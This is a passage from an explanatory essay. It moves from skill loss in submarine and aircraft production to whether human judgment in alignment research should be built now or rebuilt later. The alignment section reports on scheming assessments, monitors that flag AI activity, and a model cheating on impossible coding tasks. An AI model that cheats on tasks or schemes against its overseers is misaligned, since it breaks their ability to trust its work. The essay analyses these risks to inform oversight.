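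The ministry still had some ability to judge costs. Its own estimate was higher than the £2.4 billion it agreed to pay for designing and building three submarines and supporting them for several years. But it negotiated hard for a low price, and GEC-Marconi wanted to sign before an election that might bring in a government less willing to buy submarines. The reserve for unexpected problems fell from £451 million in the company's first proposal to £133 million in the contract.

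After that, the ministry had few ways to find out how the work was going. Nobody had a full plan for designing and building the submarine, or a system for tracking progress. The design office was near London, hundreds of miles from the shipyard, and relations between the two were poor. The seriousness of the problems became clear only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract was signed.

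RAND doubts that the ministry could have done much even if it had known earlier. The ministry had given up authority over the design, and it was reluctant to demand changes that might raise a price it thought was fixed. An AI company that bought or automated its alignment research could end up in a similar position. It would need people who can recognize a bad result and have the power to stop the work.

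### Delay and cost

By August 2002 the program was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The ministry renegotiated the contract in December 2003, adding about £430 million. BAE Systems, which had taken over GEC-Marconi's submarine business, absorbed about £250 million of the overrun. A further increase of £580 million followed in 2007. In 2009 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price and that the first submarine was 57 months late. The navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010.

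These figures overstate the damage from the gap, because they compare the outcome with a price that was too low from the start. The 2007 increase came from inflation and from assumptions about the shipyard's schedule that had proved wrong. BAE also said that stricter nuclear safety regulation had greatly raised its costs.

A narrower measure covers design work alone. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), RAND compared Astute with three American classes.

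| Submarine class | Growth in design cost | Growth in design time |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (US) | 42% | 45% |
| Seawolf (US) | 212% | 107% |
| Virginia (US) | 12% | 12% |
| Astute (UK) | 112% | 84% |

Astute went much further over budget than Ohio or Virginia, but Seawolf did worse still, even though American designers had worked on nuclear submarines without a break. Two rival shipyards had shared the Seawolf design, and the US Navy wanted a large advance in performance. Since practiced designers can overrun their budgets by anywhere from 12% to 212%, Astute's overrun alone cannot show how much the gap added to its cost. RAND bases its view that the gap was a major cause more on particular failures, such as the missing suppliers and the trouble with testing.

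### Borrowing designers from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry turned to General Dynamics Electric Boat, the Connecticut company that had designed the Virginia class. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on Astute, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They helped BAE set up the design software, and they produced detailed drawings for construction. They also taught the yard to stand hull sections on end while fitting them out, so that workers could install more equipment before joining the sections.

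Under a separate contract with the ministry, Electric Boat helped draw up the overall plan that the program had lacked, and improved the system for tracking progress against it. One of its employees eventually became BAE's project director for Astute, in charge of everything needed to deliver the submarines.

The design began to make progress, and the shipyard launched Astute in June 2007. RAND gives Electric Boat part of the credit. But the ministry renegotiated the contract the year the Americans arrived, and it later raised its staff at Barrow from four to more than 30. BAE's own designers were also gaining experience, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes. Even with the help, the project missed its original schedule, and Astute still had unresolved problems and unfinished trials when the navy commissioned it. Some people told RAND that the yard had not yet applied all the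 lessons of the first submarine to the later ones.

Still, a fairly small group of experienced people seems to have made a large difference, even though most of them worked across the Atlantic. This was partly because they brought working methods as well as advice. For example, Electric Boat had already learned how much a shipyard must modify design software before it is useful for submarines. Britain could hire such people only because an ally had kept designing submarines. Some of them were probably available because the Virginia design was nearly finished.

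### Keeping a core team or rebuilding one

The US Navy soon faced a similar problem when design work on the Virginia class ended. For the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, it had no new design to follow. It asked RAND whether the shipyards should keep some designers without enough work for them or let them go and rebuild the teams later, and RAND cited Astute as a warning.

Most statistical estimates of forgetting come from production, so RAND built a simulation for designers. Every design is partly new anyway, which RAND expected to reduce the loss from a gap, but designers take longer than production workers to acquire their expertise, which it expected to increase the loss. The simulation covered changes in the workforce over time as people joined, gained experience, retired or left. New designers produced less than experienced ones and took up some of their colleagues'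 time, so a team with many newcomers fell behind. RAND assumed that each 1% of delay raised the cost of the design by 1%.

Electric Boat had listed 639 technical skills needed to design a submarine. Nearly 40% took at least five years of experience to develop, and about 10% took ten years. RAND used the shipyards' estimates of how quickly newcomers became productive and how many a company could absorb. Its count of mentors for a new design left out designers who supported existing submarines, because both yards believed these designers began to lose their proficiency in new design after about a year.

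In a simplified example from the study, a new designer starts at half productivity and reaches full productivity in the eighth year, and the team can grow by no more than a quarter each year. If the team shrinks to a tenth of its future peak during the gap, the next design costs 20% more and takes 70% longer than if everyone had stayed. If half the team stays, the cost rises by 9% and there is no delay. Faster hiring shortens the delay but hardly changes the cost, while faster learning mainly reduces the cost. In this model, the number of newcomers the remaining staff can take on limits how fast the team can be rebuilt.

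For the actual comparison, RAND assumed that the next design would start in 2014, take 15 years and need about as much work as the Virginia class, 35 million hours. It ran the model for each of the two American yards that design nuclear submarines, with costs in 2006 dollars.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard lets designers go and rebuilds | About 3 years | About 7 years |
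| Total cost if it rebuilds | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Cheapest number of designers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of keeping them through the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost with the core team, including the gap | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if design starts in 2009 and takes 20 years | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

Keeping a core team saved 10% at Electric Boat and 36% at Newport News, where less other design work was due to continue. The cheapest option was to start designing the next submarine early and work more slowly, which would give the designers real work and almost eliminate the gap. In *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, a summary of the study, Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) recommended that the Navy seriously consider this, though they acknowledged that a submarine designed over 20 years might be out of date by its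 launch.

They also recommended spending $30 million to $35 million a year to keep a core of submarine designers at one of the Navy's research centers. This would preserve the Navy's judgment as a customer, at far less than the cost of keeping the builders' teams together.

### What would reverse the result

Keeping designers through a gap saves money only if the company doesn't keep too many. RAND found that at Electric Boat, keeping more than about 1,400 would cost more than letting designers go and rebuilding the team later. Keeping a core team would also save nothing if the next design started in 2009 and needed 30% less work than the Virginia class, because the yard's existing work would cover most of that short gap. A longer gap made keeping a core team more expensive, but rebuilding became more expensive still. With a 2018 start, keeping the core would save Electric Boat 28% to 31%.

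RAND varied its assumptions about how fast newcomers learned, how many people left and how quickly the yards could hire. The best number of designers to keep at Electric Boat fell to 650 under favorable assumptions and rose to 1,000 under unfavorable ones. The yards supplied the original estimates and would be paid for any designers they kept. RAND compared the figures with those from other shipyards, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. Rebuilding would also have looked cheaper if RAND had counted the people supporting existing submarines as potential mentors.

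Other simplifications favored rebuilding. RAND assumed that a yard could recover the skills no matter how few people remained, and it left out the cost of building from unfinished drawings, which had been high at Barrow.

The calculation also assumes that there will be a next submarine. If the Navy had canceled it, the money spent on a core team would have bought very little. The team would also have needed work that preserved its skills. RAND considered upgrades to the Virginia class, work on surface ships and designs that nobody intended to build. Germany paid for a new submarine design every six years, many of which it never built. Such projects usually employ only 25 to 50 people, who don't find out through construction or testing whether their ideas were good. The American warhead designers who worked on the Reliable Replacement Warhead had the same problem.

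Joint work with Britain was another possibility, and it began in late 2008, when Electric Boat started designing a missile compartment for both countries' next missile submarines. As a result, the long gap RAND had modeled never occurred, and nobody can check its estimates against what happened.

### Dreadnought and SSN-AUKUS

RAND had given Britain similar advice in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), which recommended keeping a core of designers when work was scarce and collaborating with other countries. Since then Barrow has moved from Astute to the Dreadnought class, which will replace the Vanguard submarines, without another long break in design work. Barrow laid the keel of the first Dreadnought submarine in March 2025, and the navy expects it to enter service in the early 2030s.

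The next attack submarine, SSN-AUKUS, is a joint project with Australia and the United States. In June 2025 the British government said it would build up to 12 of them, the first due in the late 2030s. Barrow may now struggle with too much work at once. In its American study, RAND warned that designing two submarines at overlapping times could require more experienced people than a country has, especially soon after a gap. Australia also intends to build SSN-AUKUS submarines. It has never built a nuclear-powered vessel, so it will depend on foreign experts even more than Barrow did in 2003.

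## The Lockheed TriStar and the measurement of forgetting

Nobody measured how fast the Barrow shipyard lost its skills. Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss in factories that make the same product many times, by tracking the hours of labor each unit takes. Their best-known aircraft study covers the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that Lockheed built in California from 1970 to 1984.

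### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that aircraft took less labor as a factory built more of them. Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 percent learning curve," in which labor per aircraft falls by 20% each time the total number built doubles. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. The formula is:

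L = A × E⁻ᵇ

L is the labor needed to build one aircraft, A is the labor for the first one, and E is the factory's experience, which in the simplest version is the number of aircraft built so far. The exponent b measures how fast the factory learns. Doubling E multiplies the labor by 2⁻ᵇ, so a 20% learning rate means b is about 0.32.

Government cost estimators still use a version of this curve that tracks the average cost of all units produced so far. In an example from GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, and each doubling of the number produced cuts the average by 10%. The first 20 units average $90 and the first 40 average $81.

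Costs fall in a chemical plant mainly because engineers keep adjusting the process, but in an aircraft factory they fall mainly because workers improve with repetition. Workers can also leave or get out of practice. The simple learning curve doesn't account for this, because it gives an aircraft built ten years ago as much weight as one built last month.

### Adding forgetting to the formula

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, corrected this with a formula that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had introduced ten years earlier:

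Eₜ = δ × Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

This month's experience (Eₜ) is last month's experience multiplied by the monthly retention rate (δ), plus last month's output (qₜ₋₁). If δ is 1, the factory forgets nothing and the formula gives the ordinary learning curve.

Suppose a factory retains 96% of its experience each month. If it builds nothing, about 61% remains after a year (0.96^12 ≈ 0.61), and half remains after 17 months. With a 20% learning rate, the first aircraft after a year's pause would take about 17% more labor than the last one before it.

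The formula also implies that recovery is slow. A factory that works at a steady rate for many years eventually forgets as much each month as it learns. With 96% retention, its experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output. A year's pause would cut that to about 15 months' worth, and another year at the old rate would bring it back only to 19. Labor per aircraft would still be about 9% higher than before the pause. To catch up sooner, the factory would have to build faster than it used to.

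These calculations are illustrative. They combine Benkard's 96% estimate for the TriStar with the traditional learning rate of 20%. Benkard estimated a learning rate of about 36%, at which a year's pause would raise labor per aircraft by about 36% rather than 17%. Lockheed never stopped building TriStars for a year, so both figures extrapolate beyond the data.

### What happened to the TriStar

Lockheed gave Benkard the direct labor hours for nearly all of the 250 aircraft. The figures cover parts production, assembly and flight tests at Lockheed's California plants, but not the wings, tail and other large pieces that it bought from subcontractors. Most earlier research had used military aircraft, which factories tend to build at a steady rate. Forgetting is hard to detect when output is steady, because a 20% learning rate with no forgetting can produce much the same curve as a 25% learning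 rate with some. TriStar output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, which makes these two cases easier to tell apart.

At first the TriStar followed the usual learning curve. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 labor hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours per aircraft then began to rise during a slump in air travel, when Lockheed was building few aircraft, and reached another peak at the 181st aircraft in March 1980, when output had recovered. A peak while the company was expanding again is what one would expect if many of the workers were new to their jobs. If Lockheed had simply kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest.

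Benkard thought layoffs were an important cause, and that the union contract made them worse. When Lockheed cut jobs, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could then displace others. When it expanded, it had to fill openings from within where it could, and each promotion left another opening. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar jobs. Lockheed managers said the company had provoked a strike in late 1977 to get rid of this rule, but the union kept it.

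A new variant also raised labor hours. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Benkard estimated that experience building one version counted only about 70% toward building the other, although the same plants built both. The first -500 therefore took about 25% more labor than another aircraft of the older type would have. If Lockheed had kept building both versions in equal numbers, each aircraft would have taken about 11% more labor than if the company had built only one version.

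The estimated monthly retention rate is 95% if experience carries over fully between versions of the aircraft and 96% if it does not. Adding forgetting to the ordinary learning curve explained more than three quarters of the variation that the curve alone had left unexplained.

A simpler explanation, that building two versions at once is inefficient, fits the data almost as well overall. Benkard rejected it because labor hours started to rise before the -500 arrived and kept rising for about two years afterward, while the number of versions stayed the same. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on the timing of a few events for one aircraft.

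Benkard also calculated how much labor other production schedules would have required. Spreading the same aircraft evenly over the years would have raised the average slightly, from about 382,000 hours per aircraft to 385,000. Building a single version at 40 a year would have cut it to about 325,000, because workers would have had less time to forget. This faster schedule makes sense only for a company that will never need the skill again. RAND recommended nearly the opposite for American submarine designers, because the Navy would need their skills for the next class.

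### Strikes and missing parts

Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argued that studies can overestimate the rate of forgetting when they leave out other disruptions to a factory. Two of them had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and knew how its production line ran.

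Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the economists' evidence. They first looked at costs around strikes at both companies, when managers and supervisors keep some production going without the workers. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal. The economists then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. Grounded aircraft can affect production because airlines sometimes demand that a factory take parts from unfinished aircraft to repair them. The model matched the MD-80's costs closely. When they applied it to the TriStar, forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had found.

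The comparison of strikes is weaker evidence against Benkard than it looks, because most of the same people return to the same jobs after a strike, whereas Benkard was describing what happens when people leave or change jobs. If anything, the strikes show that a team can keep its skills through a short interruption if it stays together. The parts shortages are a more serious objection, because they would be most common when a company is trying to expand after a slump, which is when the TriStar's labor hours were high. But the economists had no data on shortages at Lockheed and used a substitute measure. Their result suggests that 96% is a low estimate of monthly retention rather than a typical one, and the true rate for the TriStar is uncertain.

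### The Liberty ships

A similar dispute surrounds the Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that 16 shipyards delivered 2,699 of them over four years. Economists like this case because many yards built the same ship, and later yards started with less experience than earlier ones.

Argote, Beckman and Epple found in 1990 that shipyards very quickly lost what they had learned. Benkard puts the loss at 15% to 25% a month in the two earlier studies of forgetting, this one and one of service franchises. At those rates, little of what a yard had learned would remain after a year.

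Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives to account for differences in what each yard was building. Otherwise, a yard's switch to a less familiar ship could look like forgetting. Thompson's estimated rates of forgetting were far lower and, in his words, "may well be zero." The Financial Times' *How economies forget* reports them as a loss of 3% to 6% a month and does not treat them as negligible.

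The table shows how much the disagreement matters. The last two columns are calculated from the monthly rates. The final column also assumes a 20% learning rate and a year without output, and is illustrative because each study estimated its own learning rate.

| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after a year | Extra labor per unit after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15–25% | 3–14% | About 90–200% |
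| Liberty ships, Thompson, as reported by the Financial Times | 3–6% | 48–69% | About 12–27% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's lowest possibility | 0% | 100% | None |
| TriStar, Benkard | 4% | 61% | About 17% |

Thompson's estimates deserve more weight because they come from better data on the same yards. The shipyards were expanding for much of the war, so researchers had to infer forgetting from whether recent output predicted productivity better than older output. Neither the shipyard data nor the TriStar data directly shows what happens when a factory stops production for several years.

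### What labor hours leave out

These models measure the labor hours needed to make a product already in production, but an organization can also lose the ability to make a working product at all. In the formula, experience shrinks by the same percentage every month and never reaches zero, so a factory that restarts after any gap can still make the product, but with more labor. Y-12's first new batches of Fogbank were unusable, and more hours on the same process would not have fixed them.

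The formula also treats experience as a single quantity for the whole factory. If the only person who knows how to handle a rare fault retires, labor per unit stays the same until the fault occurs. A review of the field, *Organizational forgetting Part I* (2020), lists knowledge depreciation and knowledge loss as separate subjects. The TriStar and Liberty ship estimates are about depreciation.

Depreciation can have more than one cause, and Benkard had no employment records to separate them. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used staff data from ambulance companies to distinguish turnover from the decay of individual skills, and found that the decay was sizable. This matters for preventing forgetting, because higher pay may reduce turnover but will not keep people in practice.

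Labor hours are an especially poor measure of judgment. An inspector who can no longer tell a harmless flaw from a dangerous one might pass more parts, and the factory would then appear more productive. In a 2001 version of the Liberty ship paper, Thompson found that the yards had achieved part of their gains by letting quality fall. Some of the apparent learning also came from investment in equipment. Hours per ship were therefore an imperfect measure of skill even for a simple vessel that yards built by the hundred. People do some kinds of work, such as designing a warhead or a submarine, only a few times in a career, which is too few to draw a learning curve.

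### What it would cost to build the F-22 again

The US Air Force's estimate for restarting production of the F-22, a stealth fighter, covers many of the costs that a learning curve omits. The government ended the program after 187 aircraft. In 2016 Congress asked what it would take to build 194 more, and in June 2017 the Air Force secretary, Heather Wilson, said it would be "very expensive" and that the Air Force had no plans to do it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

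Restarting F-22 production and buying 194 aircraft would have cost a little over $50 billion. The aircraft accounted for $40.4 billion, or about $208 million each, according to an Air Force statement quoted in Fighter Sweep's *F-22 Restart Officially a No Go* (2017). The restart would have cost another $9.9 billion over five years, adding about $51 million per aircraft.

The study stayed secret until Rogoway and Trevithick (2018) published it in *Here’s The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*. The study divides the one-time costs as follows, in 2016 dollars.

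| One-time cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5,768 million | 58% |
| Additional government costs | $1,498 million | 15% |
| Requalifying suppliers of parts and materials | $1,218 million | 12% |
| Other restart costs | $1,156 million | 12% |
| Refurbishing the tooling | $228 million | 2% |

The tooling is cheap because the Air Force had stored it. Congress had required a plan to preserve the F-22's special tools so that production could restart, and RAND wrote one. About 95% of the tooling still existed, and the most important pieces were in a warehouse at an Army depot in California. The study doesn't give the price of a new set, so the saving is unknown.

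Storing the tools did not prevent the larger costs. The factories had closed or switched to other aircraft, such as the F-35. The F-22's radar and engine were out of production, and its software needed replacing. The fourth "subsystem" was an allowance for anything else that turned out to be obsolete. These costs would have arisen even if the workers had forgotten nothing.

The estimate may be too high. The Air Force worried that new F-22s would take money from the F-35, and it did not consider whether the F-35's parts and suppliers could make a restart cheaper. The study cost about $37,000 and relied mainly on RAND's work from 2011. Rogoway and Trevithick suspected that the Air Force had decided on its conclusions in advance. They also found it odd that the price per aircraft fell only from $216 million to $206 million over the run, which implies less learning than most programs predict.

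The study does not list the cost of retraining people separately. Some of it is presumably included in the price of the first aircraft, and some in the costs of requalifying suppliers and restarting the line. Even if all the requalification and restart costs were for relearning, that would be about $2.4 billion, less than 5% of the total.

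## Alignment judgment: build it now or rebuild it later

When the Air Force estimated the cost of building more F-22s, it had a finished aircraft to copy. Nobody has yet aligned an AI system much more capable than the people who built it, so anyone who puts off learning alignment judgment will have little finished work to learn from. The dispute over whether to wait is mostly about how much judgment AI systems will still need from people and how long people would take to acquire it.

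### What the companies still leave to people

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have disclosed about delegating their own research to AI. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Humans still set the broad research directions and decide whether to release a model. According to the paper, the companies expect to be able to run the whole process without people by 2027 or 2028. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, a safety organization that wants the government to set a standard for such disclosures, but the figures come from the companies.

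The companies have planned for several years to automate alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team announced that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and has a similar aim. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He considers it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

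Somebody would have to decide when to place that trust in a model. Transformer asked alignment researchers what tests they would use, and they knew of no public benchmark and no agreement on what would be good enough.

### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that people can delegate alignment research only as far as they understand it. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert says it is impossible, but the client knows too little to see why. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment over to AI would be in the client's position. They could misunderstand what the AI told them and could not tell a real expert from a confident fraud. They might not notice that the work had failed, and then they could not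 improve it by trial and error.

In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and the model just produces the text that would usually follow such a question. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss then trusts the answer, although it had nothing to do with whether the plan would work. The example fits the models of 2023 better than today's, but he expected the real mistakes to be subtler.

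A better user interface might prevent some of these mistakes, but its designer would have to know which mistakes to expect. Wentworth therefore advises people to learn more about alignment before delegating it. He thinks even partial understanding helps, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the error. But he counts as expertise only knowledge of how to align systems much smarter than people, which excludes tricks that work on current models but that most researchers expect to fail later.

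A reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, since otherwise someone who solved alignment could never convince anybody else. Employers also rely on specialists whose work they could not do themselves. But the reviewer thought delegation would work only for a developer that moved in small steps and spent a lot of time thinking about each proposal, and worried that a reckless company would follow its AI's reckless advice.

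Wentworth's argument is also difficult to use against automation, because people who cannot recognize a good solution from an AI would presumably not recognize one from a colleague either. The argument is a reason to learn more about alignment, whoever ends up doing the research. But it rests on an analogy and does not establish how much understanding is enough.

### Why the results may be hard to check

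Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give a more detailed argument. They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people align the next. Before using a new system, its developers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). To isolate one problem, Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

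They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent people may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to supervise. The difficult ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, has fewer of these because researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Alignment researchers have only substitute measures, which take judgment to interpret.

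They also have to combine many results into one estimate, which is hard because the results may share a mistake. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that a system is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results. Each was certain to do so if the system was honest and had a 50% chance of doing so if it was scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there was a 10% chance that all ten relied on the same false assumption, which would have made them reassuring in any case, the probability is about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how overlooking a possible shared mistake can make an estimate wrong by a factor of ninety, even if every study was carried out as described.

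People make mistakes of both kinds without help from AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Most sciences correct such errors eventually, because researchers keep testing one another's ideas. Alignment researchers may not have time to do this, because if an assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

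Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make errors harder to find. Training rewards AI systems for work that looks right to human reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, a system might save a test under a file name that lets the model recognize it is being tested. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they will produce far more research than people can read carefully. Eventually some of that research may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

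The institute's researchers see two ways to train AI systems to do better on these tasks. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, but nobody can confirm that it has without being able to judge the harder task. The other is to break a hard question into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it until a person can settle the dispute by judging a single point. Some of the easier questions will still need judgment, and existing methods for combining the answers do not handle mistakes the answers share.

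This argument supports building judgment now, but less directly than Wentworth's does. Bowkis and colleagues think that choosing and training human judges more carefully would help, but probably not enough, because human judgment is itself limited. Most of the research they propose is about training and testing AI systems. Their evidence from current models comes mainly from tasks where the error was detectable. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. They concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the argument's worst case is a prediction about harder tasks and later systems.

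### Carlsmith's case for AI labor

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, makes the fullest argument for relying on AI in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI systems start to improve other AI systems very quickly, people working without AI help will not have time to make each new one safe.

He proposes aiming for an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. So if people could eventually align a superintelligence on their own, they could also build this intermediate system and let it do most of the remaining work much faster.

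They can do this safely only if they can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a single number, such as how often a model cheats. In what he calls normal science, people have to decide whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but they can run another one if they disagree. Mathematics also belongs in this category, since people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as philosophers do, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

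Carlsmith considers many alignment experiments normal science. In some ways they are easier than biology experiments, because researchers can look inside a model and repeat tests at computer speed. He would automate these experiments first, then use large numbers of automated researchers to find better ways of checking conceptual work, which includes identifying new threats, setting overall strategy and arguing that a system is safe. For instance, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to arrive at those results. If a method of questioning the model worked there, people would have some reason to trust that method on questions where nobody knows the answer.

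*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports the most encouraging result so far for this view. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years in the field, covering seven of its ten alignment failures. On all seven, the AI's best method did better than the best human idea, and the AI took about six hours on average to surpass that idea. Starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results. The AI cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers were paid $150.

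The comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it performed, while the AI could choose the best of about 150 methods it had tried. People also chose the benchmarks, and that choice may have required most of the judgment. Still, the study suggests that human taste in research ideas may already matter little for problems where results can be scored well.

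In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) doubts that AI labor will help alignment as much as it helps capabilities. Developers can easily score an AI's code or mathematics, but honesty and a willingness to accept correction are hard even to define. Lermen also estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would write about 10,000 times more than 1,000 people could read if they did nothing else all week. Even a much larger human field could not keep up, so its members would have to rely on AI summaries and choose carefully what to examine themselves.

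### Learning alignment in order to automate it

Carlsmith's position does not support waiting. Making the case that an alignment MVP is safe would itself be partly conceptual work, which he hopes people can do without major new ideas, though he is only "cautiously optimistic." He also lists a shortage of training data among the ways the plan could fail. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent research for an AI to learn from and few experts to give it feedback. If people put off alignment research, the AI systems meant to take it over will have less to learn from.

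Some researchers therefore want people to work on alignment now, partly or even mostly so that they can automate that work later. They expect the people who have done the research to be the ones who decide which parts to delegate and notice when the results look wrong. They accept Wentworth's advice but not his pessimism about delegation. Their goal also affects which work to choose, since someone preparing to supervise AI might learn more from trying to find flaws in research than from writing another paper.

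AI companies may be making that kind of learning harder. According to notes by the researcher David Demitri Africa, Anthropic's approach is for everyone to hand as much of their job as possible to AI. Its staff also make videos of Claude doing tasks to help people check Claude's work. Staff will get practice in supervising AI this way, but newcomers may get less practice in doing research. Nobody knows yet whether supervising AI teaches the same judgment as doing research.

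*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural, and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity first. This challenges the timing of plans to rely on AI labor. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI systems are good enough to do it. They assume that alignment research is mainly limited by intelligence, so better AI will speed it up just as the risks grow. If the paper is right, a company could have AI systems that are excellent researchers and still be unable to make good use of them in time.

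Institutional capacity includes more than the judgment of individual experts. A company also needs managers who will act on a warning, for example. But experienced people are presumably part of that capacity, so it matters whether anyone could train them in such a short period.

### How quickly people become alignment researchers

Several programs turn newcomers into alignment researchers in well under a year. The best known is MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London that pairs each participant with an experienced mentor. Over four years it has trained 446 fellows, who have helped write more than 150 papers. The other figures in the table come from Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles information on such programs.

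| Program | Length | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months | More than 40% hired full-time by Anthropic |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | All five papers from summer 2024 appeared at NeurIPS, a major AI conference |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | Some alumni work at safety organizations such as Apollo Research |

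These programs select able people, many of whom would probably have found similar jobs anyway. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, warns that its 123 respondents were disproportionately successful and engaged. Some alumni also went to work on capabilities. In 2024 MATS listed three, two of whom were helping to train new models at Anthropic.

Even so, newcomers can clearly do publishable research quickly. The first author of the study that compared AI with 28 human researchers was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. It's less clear that newcomers acquire judgment as quickly, because a job or a published paper mainly shows that somebody else approved of the work. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth makes a stronger complaint by imagining two people who each spend a few months on an alignment problem. One learns a lot, finds the problem too hard, and moves to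 another field. The other gets small but tangible results on an easier problem and stays. If this is common, short programs fill the field with people who have learned to choose tractable problems over important ones. Wentworth invented the example to illustrate selection pressure and doesn't present it as a finding about any program's alumni.

The field's standard for experience is also fairly low. To be included in the study of 28 "experienced" researchers, participants needed only one year of technical safety work and a relevant paper. Hardly anyone has had long enough to see whether their early opinions about powerful AI were right.

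Transformer estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were working seriously on catastrophic AI risks in 2018, when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and that the number had increased sixfold by 2025. That is an average doubling time of about 2.7 years. Training programs could now speed up this growth. MATS is moving to three fellowships a year and could alone train 360 people a year if each fellowship takes about 120, as recent ones have.

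But the program needs about 100 experienced researchers, at least part-time, to mentor each group of 120 newcomers. A country or company that waited until it needed thousands of alignment researchers would have to find the mentors first, and they would be busy with the emergency.

Employers have complained about a shortage of alignment researchers for years. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's team for aligning more capable systems, in a company of about 400. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to hire more, but few great researchers were working on the problem. MATS still describes the field as short of talent, though it has an interest in saying so because it trains people for the field. People who can build tests of whether an AI is ready to do safety research also seem scarce, because those with the skills are probably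 busy doing alignment research, as Transformer notes.

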